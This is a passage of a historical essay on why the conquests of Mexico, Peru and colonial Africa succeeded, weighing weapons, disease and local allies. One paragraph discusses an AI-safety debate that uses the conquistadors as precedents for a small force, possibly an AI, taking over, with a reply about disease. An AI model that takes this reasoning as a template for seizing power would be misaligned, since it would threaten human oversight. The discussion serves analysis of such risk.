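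The Spaniards and their allies finally took the island city by slowly demolishing it. They pulled down each house as they captured it and filled the canals with the rubble, so that horses and cannon could move over level ground and nobody could throw stones from the roofs. This took an enormous amount of labour, most of it from Cortés's allies. The city fell on 13 August, starving and full of disease, after a siege of nearly three months.

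### Cajamarca, 1532

Pizarro's force was much smaller. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* puts it at 260 men on the coast, 62 of them cavalry. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* lists 168 men at Cajamarca, and other counts range from 167 to about 180. Diamond says Pizarro had a dozen harquebuses, but when Pizarro mustered his men on the march, he found only three with guns. He also had two small cannon.

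The empire Pizarro entered was near the end of a civil war between two sons of the emperor Huayna Capac, who had recently died. Atahualpa, who was winning, was camped outside the highland town of Cajamarca with an army that Spanish witnesses put at 30,000 to 50,000. His people already knew something about the Spaniards' weapons. An uncle of his correctly told Pizarro's messenger that the Spaniards had only two cannon. But he badly underestimated the horses, saying that they carried no arms and that Inca lances would soon kill them.

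On 16 November 1532 Atahualpa came into the town square to meet Pizarro, while the Spaniards hid in the buildings around it. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, argues that what followed was not a battle, though popular accounts treat it as one that European weapons won. Pizarro had been exchanging friendly messages with Atahualpa and had offered to fight for him. Atahualpa left his veterans outside the town and arrived with an unarmed bodyguard, who sang as they swept the road in front of his litter. SMU's *New look at Pizarro's conquest of Inca reveals foot soldiers were awed* reports that the art historian Adam Herring sees the occasion as a display of imperial power.

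At a signal, the Spaniards fired the cannon and charged. By their own account, they killed about 2,000 people in half an hour, and Pizarro pulled Atahualpa from his litter. No Spaniard died, though Pizarro's hand was cut as he shielded Atahualpa from the other Spaniards. Spanish writers later claimed that Atahualpa's bodyguard had hidden slings and stones under their clothes. This claim would have been a convenient excuse for a massacre, and even these writers admit that nobody used a weapon against the Spaniards.

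The horses and swords made the massacre faster, but the victims were crammed into a walled square, mostly unarmed, and had come for a meeting. A similar number of men with clubs might well have seized Atahualpa too, although they would have found it harder to hold off his army if it had attacked afterwards. The Spaniards did not expect their weapons to keep them safe. Covey cites a witness who remembered men wetting themselves from fear the night before.

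Taking a ruler hostage doesn't require better technology either. Covey points out that Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525, whose army had the same kinds of weapons as theirs. At Cajamarca the capture mainly gave the Spanish time. Atahualpa kept ruling from captivity for eight months, his generals held back, and his subjects collected a ransom that filled a large room with gold. Meanwhile Diego de Almagro arrived with more than a hundred reinforcements. Pizarro then executed Atahualpa and chose another Inca prince to replace him.

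Cajamarca is therefore poor evidence about the technology gap. Covey also points out that nobody there thought the empire had fallen, and most of the fighting in Peru was still to come.

### Cuzco and the mountain passes, 1533–37

Pizarro marched on Cuzco, the Inca capital, in 1533. Atahualpa's troops attacked his advance cavalry as it climbed a steep slope at Vilcaconga and killed about six Spaniards before reinforcements arrived. Pizarro reached Cuzco in November and made another prince, Manco Inca, emperor. Manco cooperated for more than two years, then slipped away, raised an army and surrounded the city in May 1536.

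About 190 Spaniards were inside the city, some 80 of them with horses, and a larger number of native allies. Estimates of Manco's army run from 40,000 to well over 100,000. His slingers wrapped red-hot stones in cotton and set fire to the thatched roofs. His men dug pits, blocked the streets and flooded the fields around the city so that horses could not gallop. They also threw bolas, which Weapons and Warfare describes as two or three stones on a cord, at the horses' legs. For a while the Spaniards held little more than the main square.

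Manco's men also held Sacsayhuamán, the stone fortress above the city, and the Spaniards had to take it or leave Cuzco. Juan Pizarro, one of Francisco's brothers, led about fifty horsemen out through the besiegers and attacked it from the far side. An earlier jaw injury kept him from wearing his helmet, and a stone from the fortress hit him on the head and killed him, which suggests how much helmets protected the Spaniards. His comrades and their allies then climbed the walls with ladders and took the towers in hand-to-hand fighting. Horses got them to the fortress but could not help them climb the walls, so the assault supports Guilmartin and Restall on the importance of hand weapons.

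Meanwhile Francisco Pizarro was sending relief columns into the mountains from Lima, on the coast. Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui let them march into narrow gorges, then blocked the road and had his men roll boulders onto them. He destroyed several columns, including one of about 70 horsemen, and killed well over a hundred Spaniards. These men had the same swords, armour and horses as the defenders of Cuzco, but they seldom got close enough to the enemy to use them.

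In August Quizo came down to attack Lima, which stood on a flat coastal plain. Spanish cavalry charged his army as it entered the town, killing him and many of his officers. Lima also had native defenders, so the cavalry doesn't deserve all the credit. But Quizo had been wiping out Spanish columns for months, and he died in his first large battle on level ground.

Manco did better by staying in the mountains. In January 1537 Hernando Pizarro, another of the brothers, took about 100 Spaniards and perhaps 30,000 native auxiliaries to attack him at Ollantaytambo. Manco's men shot at them from steep terraces and diverted a river to flood the plain below, and some of them used captured Spanish weapons. Hernando retreated. Manco kept up the siege of Cuzco until March, when he withdrew as Almagro was returning from Chile with a large Spanish force.

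| Fight | Ground | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | Causeway with gaps, at night | Mexica |
| Otumba, July 1520 | Open plain | Spaniards and allies |
| Relief columns, 1536 | Mountain gorges | Incas |
| Lima, August 1536 | Coastal plain | Spaniards and allies |
| Ollantaytambo, January 1537 | Terraces and a flooded plain | Incas |

These are five famous fights, and Sacsayhuamán is an exception, but the pattern fits what the weapons could do. Sources disagree about how well the Incas adapted. How to Peru's *Inca Warfare* finds "a fatal lack of adaptability" in their tactics, while Meddens and Lane (2022), in *Ploughing up the battlefield; Inca warfare, conquest and resilience*, say that native people adapted quickly. The fighting of 1536 supports Meddens and Lane, because Inca commanders had found several ways to stop horses within four years of first seeing one.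 How to Peru also quotes the historian Ian Heath's observation that most of these changes were defensive. This seems the more serious limitation, since flooding a field could keep cavalry out of it but couldn't drive them out of a city.

### Which outcomes the weapons explain

Steel and horses explain the outcome of many of the battles. On open ground a few dozen riders could break up an army many times their number, and Guilmartin is right to call this a real tactical advantage. The riders lost most of that advantage on causeways and in gorges, but defenders who fought only in such places would have had to give up their fields and most of their towns, which were on fairly level ground. Manco could survive in the mountains without beating Spanish cavalry, but he had to beat it to regain his empire.

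The Spaniards probably needed their weapons to win both wars. The 190 Spaniards in Cuzco probably would not have lasted a month on foot with clubs and cotton armour. Taking away only their guns would have changed much less. Gunpowder mattered more in Mexico, because cannon did a lot of damage on the crowded causeways and Cortés needed armed ships to close the lake.

The weapons were not enough on their own. Restall points out that more Spanish expeditions failed than succeeded, including the early attempts on Yucatán. The failed expeditions had steel too. He thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very likely have failed if any one of steel, disease or divisions among the native peoples had been missing. In his account, steel kept the Spaniards alive long enough for allies to save them. That fits Cuzco well, and also the weeks after the flight from Tenochtitlan, when the survivors would have had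 nowhere to recover if Tlaxcala had turned them away.

The weapons explain much less about who ruled a generation later. After leaving Cuzco, Manco founded a small Inca state at Vilcabamba, in steep, forested country. A Spanish expedition reached it in 1539 but failed to catch him, and the state lasted 35 years, until 1572. Spanish politics contributed at least as much to this delay as the limits of cavalry did. The Spaniards spent much of this time fighting each other, then tried to negotiate, signing a treaty with the Incas in 1566. When a viceroy finally sent a serious expedition, it took Vilcabamba within months.

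In the places that Spain did hold, the men who had won the battles soon lost control. According to Cartwright, the crown replaced the conquistadors with professional administrators and permanent settlers. In 1541 supporters of Almagro, whom the Pizarros had executed, broke into Francisco Pizarro's house in Lima and killed him. Spain ruled Peru for almost three more centuries.

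## The case for disease: epidemics in the Americas and malaria in Africa

Restall named disease as one of three things without which Cortés and Pizarro would very likely have failed. Other historians consider it the most important factor. In the 1970s, William McNeill and Alfred Crosby argued that contact with Europe was bound to devastate the peoples of the Americas, who had never been exposed to diseases that Europeans had lived with for centuries. Diamond brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). He traced these diseases to the crowded farming settlements of Europe and Asia, where people lived close to their animals and caught microbes from them. The Americas had fewer animals that people could domesticate, and therefore fewer diseases of this kind.

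The argument is most persuasive when it also covers Africa. Between 1519 and 1533, small Spanish forces with swords, horses and a few slow-firing guns took the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas. The Portuguese had reached West Africa decades earlier with much the same weapons, but Europeans held little of the African interior until the late nineteenth century. Disease could explain the difference. In Mexico, smallpox killed the defenders and spared most of the invaders, while in West Africa malaria did the opposite.

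### Why smallpox killed so many people

The historian David Jones argues in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003) that popular accounts combine several claims, some of them false, when they say native Americans had "no immunity". Native Americans had normal immune systems. In 1968 the geneticist James Neel studied the first measles outbreak among the Yanomami, an isolated people in Venezuela and Brazil. Many died, but he found no evidence of an inborn weakness.

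More importantly, nobody in central Mexico had ever had smallpox. People who survive it are immune for life, and in sixteenth-century Spain nearly everyone caught it as a child. One Spanish doctor found it remarkable that a man he knew had not caught it until after the age of twenty. An outbreak in Seville therefore killed children, while one in Mexico killed people of all ages. McCaa (1995) estimates in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* that if children were a third of the Mexican population, this difference alone would have tripled the overall death rate.

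It also meant whole households fell ill together. People with severe smallpox can't fetch water or cook, and in Mexico there was often nobody well enough to do it for them. Mexican elders later told the friar Bernardino de Sahagún that many of the sick had starved. McCaa uses figures from an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898–99 to show how much nursing can matter. Of 421 patients who accepted care, 24 died, or 6 percent. In a settlement half that size whose people refused care, 163 died, or 74 percent. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but both were Hopi, so inherited differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

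Genes may still have added to the toll. The virologist Francis Black suggested that a virus grown in one person becomes more dangerous to people who resemble that person genetically, and native Americans were unusually alike in the relevant genes. Jones thinks we probably can't know how large any such effect was. He puts more weight on the hunger, exhaustion and upheaval that colonization caused. These explain a lot about later epidemics but much less about the one in 1520, when Spain did not yet govern central Mexico.

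### Mexico between the flight and the siege

The expedition Narváez led to arrest Cortés also brought smallpox. Some of the Cuban Indians with him carried the disease, which took about five months to spread inland to Tenochtitlan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1520 | Narváez lands near Veracruz |
| 30 June 1520 | The Mexica drive Cortés out of Tenochtitlan |
| September or October 1520 | Smallpox reaches the city |
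| Late November or early December 1520 | The Mexica ruler Cuitlahuac dies, and the epidemic subsides |
| Around New Year 1521 | Cortés returns to the Valley of Mexico |
| May to August 1521 | Siege and fall of the city |

Smallpox therefore played no part in the Mexica victory of June 1520 and cannot explain how Cortés survived the following weeks, but it helps explain why his second attempt went better than his first.

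Cuitlahuac had led the rising that expelled the Spaniards, and he died after a reign of eighty days. A new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns soon after taking power, to show that he could punish disloyalty. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do this before Cortés came back and began detaching the towns from the Mexica one by one, often through diplomacy. Several lords of Chalco, in the same valley, also died. Cortés told the Spanish king that many native lords were dying and that people wanted Cortés to appoint their replacements. He had a motive to say this, because he was using powers that belonged to the king. But if it was even partly true, smallpox let him fill local governments with people who owed him their positions.

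The ages of the victims also mattered. This epidemic killed or disabled men who would have been fighting within months, whereas an epidemic among children leaves an army short of men fifteen years later. Bernal Díaz, who served under Cortés, recalled that Cortés's army entered Texcoco unopposed partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight.

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman gives disease less weight. He points out that warriors were especially likely to survive smallpox, and that enough did to force Cortés into a bitter three-month siege. But Cortés was nearly captured during that siege, so he might well have lost if the city had had all its warriors and an experienced ruler. Even then, smallpox would probably have arrived eventually through regular contact, and a Spanish defeat in 1521 might only have postponed the conquest.

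### What killed the Inca emperor

Diamond tells a similar story about Peru. In his account, smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements in Panama and Colombia and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir around 1526. Their deaths set off the civil war that was ending as Pizarro arrived. Jones also says smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, but Hoffman thinks this unlikely. The surviving descriptions of the emperor's illness are second-hand and could fit more than one disease, including bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes that causes fever and later skin lesions.

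Either disease would have left the empire without a settled ruler. But if the disease was local, Europeans did not bring it, and Pizarro was lucky to arrive when he did. Peru is therefore much weaker evidence than Mexico for the claim that European diseases made conquest easier.

### The dispute over 1520

Even the Mexican epidemic has its sceptics. In the early 1990s the historian Francis Brooks argued that it was only "a mild attack of smallpox", like those in Europe at the time. He thought the stories of mass death went back to one Franciscan friar, Toribio de Motolinía, who wanted a Mexican equivalent of the ten plagues of Egypt, and that later chroniclers had copied him.

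McCaa began with some sympathy for this argument and lost it as he read the sources. In August 1520, some twenty years before Motolinía wrote, a Spanish judge who had sailed with Narváez reported that smallpox had done great harm on the mainland. Native annals, which recorded the most important events of each year, often list smallpox for 1520. The annals of the town of Tecamachalco mention the epidemic but not the Spanish conquest. Brooks also denied that any source gives smallpox as the cause of Cuitlahuac's death, but McCaa lists several that do.

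Part of the trouble is that historians usually quote a shortened copy of Motolinía's history, in which the copyist exaggerated the death toll to more than half the people in most provinces. McCaa shows that a fuller and more reliable version gives the toll as half in some provinces and a little less in others.

McCaa is more convincing than Brooks about severity. A disease as mild as Brooks describes is unlikely to have killed so many adult rulers within a few months. But stories and annals aren't enough to calculate a death rate, and McCaa doesn't claim they are. He thinks the epidemic killed between a tenth and a half of the population, "perhaps near the mid-point", which would be about 30 percent. A conquistador who fought in the siege said more than a quarter died. PBS's *How smallpox devastated the Aztecs* gives 40 percent for Tenochtitlan, which is possible but much more exact than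 the evidence allows.

### Deaths before and after the victory

The much larger figures often quoted, of 90 percent or more, are for population loss over about a century. Nobody knows the starting population. McCaa lists estimates for Mexico in 1519 of 4.5 million to 30 million. For the somewhat larger region of Mesoamerica, the anthropologist Rebecca Storey gives a recent range of 16 million to nearly 30 million. For the Americas as a whole, Jones reports estimates of 8 million to 112 million.

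Historians agree more about the rate of decline than about the starting population. Most estimates for central Mexico imply that the population fell by more than half during the sixteenth century, and probably by more than three quarters. Discover's *Megadeath in Mexico* estimates that it fell from about 22 million to about 2 million by 1600, and suggests that later epidemics may have killed the most people. Sahagún, who lived through the epidemic of 1545, thought it deadlier than the smallpox of 1520 and claimed to have buried 10,000 people in one district. But two local historians writing in the 1580s considered the 1520 epidemic the worst.

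Suppose 100 people lived in central Mexico in 1519. If smallpox killed 30 of them, 70 were alive when the siege began. If only 10 people lived there in 1600, then two thirds of the fall in population came after the Spaniards had won. Those later losses can't have caused the victory, and some were a result of it. Hoffman cites a demographic study which concludes that the population would have recovered from the epidemics if conquest had not also broken up families. The Spaniards took men away to work and women into their own households, so fewer children were born. The later deaths are relevant to why Spanish rule lasted, because a population shrinking this fast will presumably find it harder to throw out its rulers.

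Mixing up the two periods has confused a debate about AI. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that small forces with modest advantages have sometimes conquered huge regions. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, objected that disease had destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo replied that even after losing 90 percent of their people, the defenders would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society which loses 90 percent of its people has hardly any chain of command left.

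Barnett is probably right about a loss that large, but the Mexica had not lost that many people when Cortés besieged them. Kokotajlo himself later suggested that the toll by then was closer to 50 percent, and compared it with the Black Death, which most European states survived. A loss of 30 percent would also leave a working government and an army. The Mexica plainly still had both, since they spent the summer of 1521 planting underwater stakes against Cortés's ships and ambushing his men.

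### Malaria and the African interior

In West Africa, European newcomers were the ones who lacked protection against disease. Philip Curtin (1961) estimates in *The White Man's Grave* that in the later eighteenth century between 300 and 700 of every 1,000 European arrivals died in their first year. After that, the annual death rate among survivors was 80 to 120 per 1,000. Malaria was probably the biggest killer, followed by yellow fever.

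In parts of Africa, a person could expect a hundred or more infectious mosquito bites a year. African children caught malaria soon after birth, and a great many died. The survivors built up a resistance that kept later attacks mild, as long as mosquitoes kept reinfecting them. Curtin stresses that people overwhelmingly acquired this protection in childhood rather than inheriting it. A European who arrived as an adult had to go through the same process.

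The difference was clearest in Sierra Leone. *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)* reports that fevers killed 41 percent of the British soldiers there each year between 1816 and 1837, compared with 0.2 percent of local African troops. At that rate, a British garrison of 1,000 would have had about 350 men left after two years. A government might accept such losses to hold a coastal fort, but an inland conquest required thousands of men to march for months and then stay.

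Barnett argued against Kokotajlo by contrasting Africa with the Americas, and added that many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. That claim is doubtful, because most African peoples made iron tools and weapons, and many West African states had horses and, later, guns. A steel sword gives much less of an advantage over an iron spear than over a wooden club. The comparison was meant to isolate the effect of disease, but the technology gap also differed between the two regions.

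Europeans also had less reason to invade Africa, because for centuries they could buy gold and enslaved people from African rulers on the coast. Even so, the history of southern Africa suggests that malaria held them back too. The Dutch settled in 1652 at the Cape, which has no malaria, and their descendants had moved hundreds of miles inland by 1800. Europeans made no similar advance from the Guinea coast, where they had been trading for much longer.

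### Whether quinine opened Africa

Headrick counted quinine among the technologies that made the conquest of Africa possible. It comes from cinchona bark, which British doctors had known about since the seventeenth century. In 1768 James Lind advised regular doses in wine for people who had already had one attack of fever. But doctors could not tell one tropical fever from another, and in the 1790s one of them reported that the bark had failed in an epidemic that was really yellow fever. By the 1820s British doctors had largely stopped using the bark.

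They replaced it with treatments that must have killed some of their patients. According to Curtin, a doctor would take 20 to 50 ounces of blood at the start of a fever, and sometimes more than 100 in total, from a body that holds about 180. He would then give large doses of a mercury compound, which dehydrated the patient further. The terrible death rate in Sierra Leone comes from these same years. If death rates later fell, some of the improvement must have come from doctors doing less harm, so a simple comparison of rates before and after quinine overstates the drug's effect.

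The most famous test of quinine came in 1854, when the Scottish doctor William Balfour Baikie took the steamer Pleiad up the Niger. McConnaha's *The forgotten man of Africa* describes the voyage as a trial of a cure for malaria. Baikie gave his crew quinine, and all twelve Europeans survived, an impressive result after the earlier disasters on the river. But the survival of twelve men on a boat doesn't show that quinine could protect an army.

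The evidence on armies is much less favourable to Headrick. Cohen found in *Malaria and French Imperialism* (1983) that the French used surprisingly little quinine even in the early twentieth century. In 1902, the school that trained their colonial officials still taught that malaria came from bad air. On the French expedition into the western Sudan in the 1880s, mostly in what is now Mali, European soldiers died at a rate of 280 per 1,000. This was nearly as high as the lower end of Curtin's range for eighteenth-century newcomers, but the French kept advancing.

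Death rates did fall, but mainly after the fighting was over. Cohen gives these figures for French troops in three other colonies:

| Colony | Earlier deaths per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 in 1892 |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 77 (1837–47) | 11 |
| Tunisia | 61 (1881) | 12 |
| Cochinchina (southern Vietnam) | 115 (1861) | 29 |

Cohen concludes that conquest made the colonies healthier for Europeans, rather than better health making conquest possible. Once the French controlled a territory, they could give their men decent housing and supplies. None of the three colonies is in tropical Africa, but the same pattern held more widely. According to the synopsis of Curtin's later book *Disease and Empire* at the bookseller Powell's, European soldiers' death rates fell by nearly 90 percent between 1815 and 1914, mainly among men in barracks. On campaign in the tropics, disease killed soldiers at the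 same rates as before.

The French dealt with malaria largely by sending fewer Frenchmen. They recruited Africans in the territories they had already taken and used them to conquer the next ones. Kitchener did something similar at Omdurman, where more than two thirds of his army was Egyptian or Sudanese. Malaria may well have delayed the conquest of Africa for centuries, but quinine probably did not end the delay, and Headrick seems to have overrated its importance to armies. It was more useful to the explorers, traders and officials who had to live in the interior for years.

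### Why Europeans, why Asia, and why the allies' deaths matter

Hoffman's broadest objection is that Europeans were not the only people with protection against smallpox. The Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians had lived with the same diseases, and any of them could have benefited in the same way if they had reached Mexico first. This is true, but disease could have decided whether Cortés beat the Mexica without explaining why the invaders came from Spain instead of China.

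Asia is a more serious problem for the disease explanation. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized several strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents came from richer and more populous societies, and Kokotajlo notes that in several battles they had more cannon than he did. They were also as resistant to smallpox as the Portuguese, so disease did not help him.

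Barnett answered that Albuquerque took trading ports, not whole civilizations. Kokotajlo replied that one of the ports, Malacca, was a state in its own right, but Barnett's distinction still seems important. A fleet can supply a fortified harbour without controlling the country behind it. The Portuguese did not go on to conquer the great inland states of Asia, as one would expect if small European forces needed disease to take a whole empire. But Britain later conquered India, and Hoffman points out in Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* that disease can't explain this either.

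Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, which is the other difficulty with the case for disease. It reached Tlaxcala before Tenochtitlan and killed Maxixcatzin, the lord who had persuaded the Tlaxcalans to stay loyal after the Spaniards' flight. Suppose that 100,000 allies and 900 Spaniards had faced 100,000 Mexica, and that smallpox then killed 30 percent of the native soldiers on both sides but none of the Spaniards. Cortés's side would have gone only from 0.9 percent larger than its enemy to 1.3 percent larger.

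If the epidemic helped Cortés, it must have done so mainly through politics. He could replace dead allied lords with men loyal to him, whereas the Mexica lost an effective war leader just when their subject towns were deciding whom to support. Maxixcatzin's death could have hurt Cortés just as badly if it had come a few months earlier, before the Tlaxcalans had committed themselves. None of this would have helped a commander without allies much, since 900 healthy Spaniards could not have besieged Tenochtitlan on their own even after the epidemic.

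## The case for local allies: conquest with the help of the conquered

Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the people who attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, according to Restall's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Restall argues that it takes a large dose of prejudice to see the siege as simply Spanish. With roughly 1,000 Spaniards in the field, that share implies an army of more than 100,000. Nobody counted the allies, so the true share could easily have been 2 percent, but that would hardly affect his argument.

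Most of the attackers were Nahuas, like the Mexica themselves, and most had been subjects of the empire. Texcoco, where Cortés prepared the siege, was one of the three cities that jointly ruled it. Its royal family had been fighting over the throne before Cortés landed, and one of the claimants, Ixtlilxochitl, sided with Cortés. Historians who stress the allies therefore describe central Mexico as already full of wars and feuds, which Cortés joined at the head of a small and unusually well-armed contingent.

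### What the Mexican allies wanted

Tlaxcala, an independent state in the next valley to the east, had held out against the Mexica for decades. It shared its region with three other powers: Cholula, Huejotzingo and Tepeaca, where the Mexica collected their tribute. Noticonquista (2020), a history project of Mexico's national university, says the division among these powers greatly helped Cortés.

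In September 1519 the Tlaxcalans and the Otomi, who lived on their northern frontier, fought Cortés in several battles. Bernal Díaz recalled that the Tlaxcalans later apologized, saying they had mistaken the Spaniards for friends of Moctezuma because so many of his subjects were marching with them. After the two sides made peace, 10,000 to 20,000 Tlaxcalan warriors joined about 500 Spaniards, according to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*.

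The first city the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans attacked together was Cholula, an enemy of Tlaxcala, where they killed thousands of people. Cortés had hoped to ally with the city, but the Tlaxcalan leader Xicotencatl the Elder did all he could to persuade him to attack it, according to the American Historical Association's *Divisions and conflicts between the Tlaxacalans and the Mexicas*. If so, Tlaxcala was using the Spaniards against its neighbours within weeks of meeting them.

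The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021), lists what Tlaxcala offered in return: tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and local warfare, food, and a safe place to retreat to. He thinks the two sides understood the alliance differently. A victorious city in central Mexico normally taxed the people it defeated but left their rulers, gods and markets alone. The Tlaxcalans probably expected the Spaniards to behave like any other strong ally, and had no reason to foresee an empire that would change their religion and send governors.

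For a while their expectation looked reasonable. Restall writes that when Tenochtitlan fell, Texcoco and Tlaxcala were the states best placed to dominate the region, and that the thousand Spaniards there were very far from controlling Mexico. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans were using the Spaniards at least as much as the Spaniards were using them. This changed over the following decades as more Spaniards arrived, epidemics reduced the native population, and the allies went on fighting for Spain. Nahua soldiers outnumbered Spaniards on campaigns as far away as Guatemala. Townsend, in *The 1522 Collective*, says Spain and its allies took nearly a century to subdue all of Mexico and Central America.

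### How the allies remembered it

The allies' own accounts confirm that they helped a lot, but the details are less reliable because many were petitions. The *Historia de Tlaxcala*, compiled for King Philip II, shows people giving Cortés turkeys as he enters their territory, but other sources report a fight there. The Huamantla Map, which Otomi artists painted in the later sixteenth century, also shows gifts, along with Spaniards on horseback beheading people.

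In its 1560 *Letter to the King of Spain*, the council of Huejotzingo, a smaller ally, complained to Philip about the town's taxes. The council wrote that the town had fed and clothed the Spaniards, carried their wounded, and supplied wood and pitch for the boats they used against the Mexica. It also claimed that the Tlaxcalans often ran away, and that the Spaniards hanged several Tlaxcalan nobles for fighting badly. Both towns had reason to exaggerate their loyalty and belittle their rivals. But a petition based on war service would have been pointless if Spanish officials had believed that Spaniards won the war alone.

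The two towns got different rewards. Tlaxcala kept partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" through the sixteenth century, and Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* adds that its people received privileges other natives did not have, such as keeping their own surnames. According to World History Commons, Huejotzingo had some success in court in 1538, when the king ordered colonial administrators to return two thirds of the tribute they had taken. But by 1560, officials were raising its annual tribute from about 2,000 pesos to 14,800. The council appealed, writing that its nobles now ate and dressed like commoners, but the appeal failed.

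### The Inca civil war

Pizarro arrived at the end of a war much larger than any of the feuds around Tenochtitlan. After Huayna Capac died, his son Huascar took the throne in Cuzco, while another son, Atahualpa, commanded the veteran army in the north, around Quito. They fought for several years. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huascar, occupied Cuzco and killed many of his relatives. Atahualpa, by then a prisoner of the Spaniards at Cajamarca, had Huascar put to death.

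Huascar's surviving supporters therefore saw the Spaniards as the people who had captured and then killed their worst enemy, Atahualpa. Manco Inca, one of these supporters, had been hiding from Atahualpa's troops when he met Pizarro outside Cuzco. Once Pizarro had made him emperor, Manco raised thousands of soldiers to help drive Atahualpa's army out of the region. The alliance served him well until he found that the Spaniards intended to stay in charge.

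The empire was also fairly young, and many of its subjects disliked it. The Cañari, in what is now southern Ecuador, had backed Huascar, and Atahualpa had massacred them for it. They fought for the Spaniards in the north and later in Cuzco. So did the Chachapoya, a people of the north-eastern Andes who had repeatedly rebelled against the Incas. The Huanca, who lived on the road between Cajamarca and Cuzco, supplied soldiers, porters, llamas and maize. Years later, their lords presented a Spanish court with knotted-string accounts of what they had supplied and, listed separately, what the Spaniards had looted.

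These alliances help explain how fewer than 200 Spaniards survived Manco's siege of Cuzco in 1536. Some of Manco's relatives stayed on the Spanish side. Witnesses later testified that troops had come to Lima from Huaylas, whose ruler, Contarhuacho, was the mother of Francisco Pizarro's Inca partner. But numbers did not guarantee victory either, as Hernando Pizarro's defeat at Ollantaytambo showed.

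Atahualpa's victory might have worked against the Spaniards if they had come a few years later, because by then he could have been an experienced emperor without serious rivals. The Cañari would still have hated him, but acting on that hatred would have been much more dangerous.

### Colonial armies in India and Africa

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the invaders also hired soldiers from the regions they were conquering and trained them as regular troops.

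| Army | Regular soldiers (approximate) | Indian or African share (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Clive's at Plassey, Bengal, 1757 | 3,000 | 70% |
| All East India Company armies, early 1857 | 275,000 | over 80% |
| French column that took Ségou, in what is now Mali, 1890 | 740 | 85% |
| Royal Niger Company's at Bida, Nigeria, 1897 | 530 | over 90% |
| Kitchener's at Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 | 68% |

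These percentages do not measure political support. Most of the men were employees who fought for pay and might leave for a better offer. Cambridge University Press describes an Indian officer, Madar Khan, who quit the Company's army in 1797 because it had jailed a local holy man. He took several dozen soldiers with him to the state of Hyderabad, where he got a promotion and higher pay. An army like this depends on a reliable treasury as well as on divisions among local people.

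The Company also had allies who were not on its payroll. At Plassey, most of the army of Bengal's ruler, the nawab, stood aside because its commander, Mir Jafar, had agreed to let Clive win in return for the throne. Espionage, bribery and arranged defections among Maratha commanders finally decided the Maratha war of 1803, according to *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, a book review from RUSI, a British defence institute. The historian Tirthankar Roy puts more weight on Indian merchants and bankers, who feared the collapse of their states more than they feared British rule. A review in Open, an Indian magazine, quotes his conclusion about the Company that "many Indians wanted it to rule India".

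Allies mattered more in some African wars than in others, and in Matabeleland they were useful but probably not necessary. Khama III, king of the Ngwato, a Tswana people in what is now Botswana, had long feared Ndebele raids. In 1893 he brought nearly 2,000 men to join a second British column advancing from the south. The column drew away part of Lobengula's army, but it fought its only real battle on 2 November, the day after Forbes had won at Bembezi. Khama then took his men home, partly because he had heard of smallpox ahead. The alliance served him well. Two years later he and two other Tswana rulers went to London to oppose Rhodes's plans to take over their countries, and largely succeeded.

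In Uganda the allies did most of the fighting. The kingdom of Buganda had split into armed Protestant, Catholic and Muslim parties before Frederick Lugard arrived in 1890 for a British trading company. Lugard helped the Protestants win. In 1893 the British invaded Bunyoro, Buganda's neighbour and old rival, with a few hundred Sudanese regulars and perhaps 15,000 Ganda, the people of Buganda. The Ganda received several of Bunyoro's counties, and Ganda chiefs went on to govern other parts of Uganda for the British, so the allies affected lasting rule as much as the war itself.

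The Bambara at Ségou did much worse. They joined the French in 1890 to recover the city from the Tukulor, who had taken it a generation earlier. The French put a Bambara king, Mari Diarra, back on the throne and executed him within a few months.

### MacDonald's theory of social ties

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald tries to explain why some invaders found allies like these more easily than others. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) contains three reviews of the book and his reply.

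His argument has four steps:

1. An invader far from home is short of soldiers, supplies and information, and local elites can provide all three.
2. The invader has to know which of these people are reliable, and they have to believe his promises. Years of trade, diplomacy or other dealings help with both.
3. Resistance also requires cooperation. Local leaders who already deal with one another find it easier to share its costs and agree on a common cause.
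4. Conquest is therefore easiest when the invader has many ties to local elites and they have few ties to one another. The reverse situation is hardest.

| | Local elites have few ties to one another | Local elites have many ties to one another |
|---|---|---|
| The invader has many ties to them | Easiest conquest | Allies available, but organized resistance |
| The invader has few ties to them | Weak resistance, but few reliable allies | Hardest conquest |

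By ties MacDonald means dealings that were substantial, went both ways and lasted. He also considers how many of the important people had them.

He developed the theory because he thought military superiority could not explain why some conquests were easy and others ruinous. If Europeans nearly always had better weapons, a theory based on weapons predicts success everywhere and explains little of the difference. He also doubts that the advantage was as large in practice as on paper. The best regiments and equipment usually stayed in Europe, shipping anything to distant wars was hard, and defenders knew the terrain. He does not accept political will as the explanation either, since enthusiasm for a war depends on how easy it proves.

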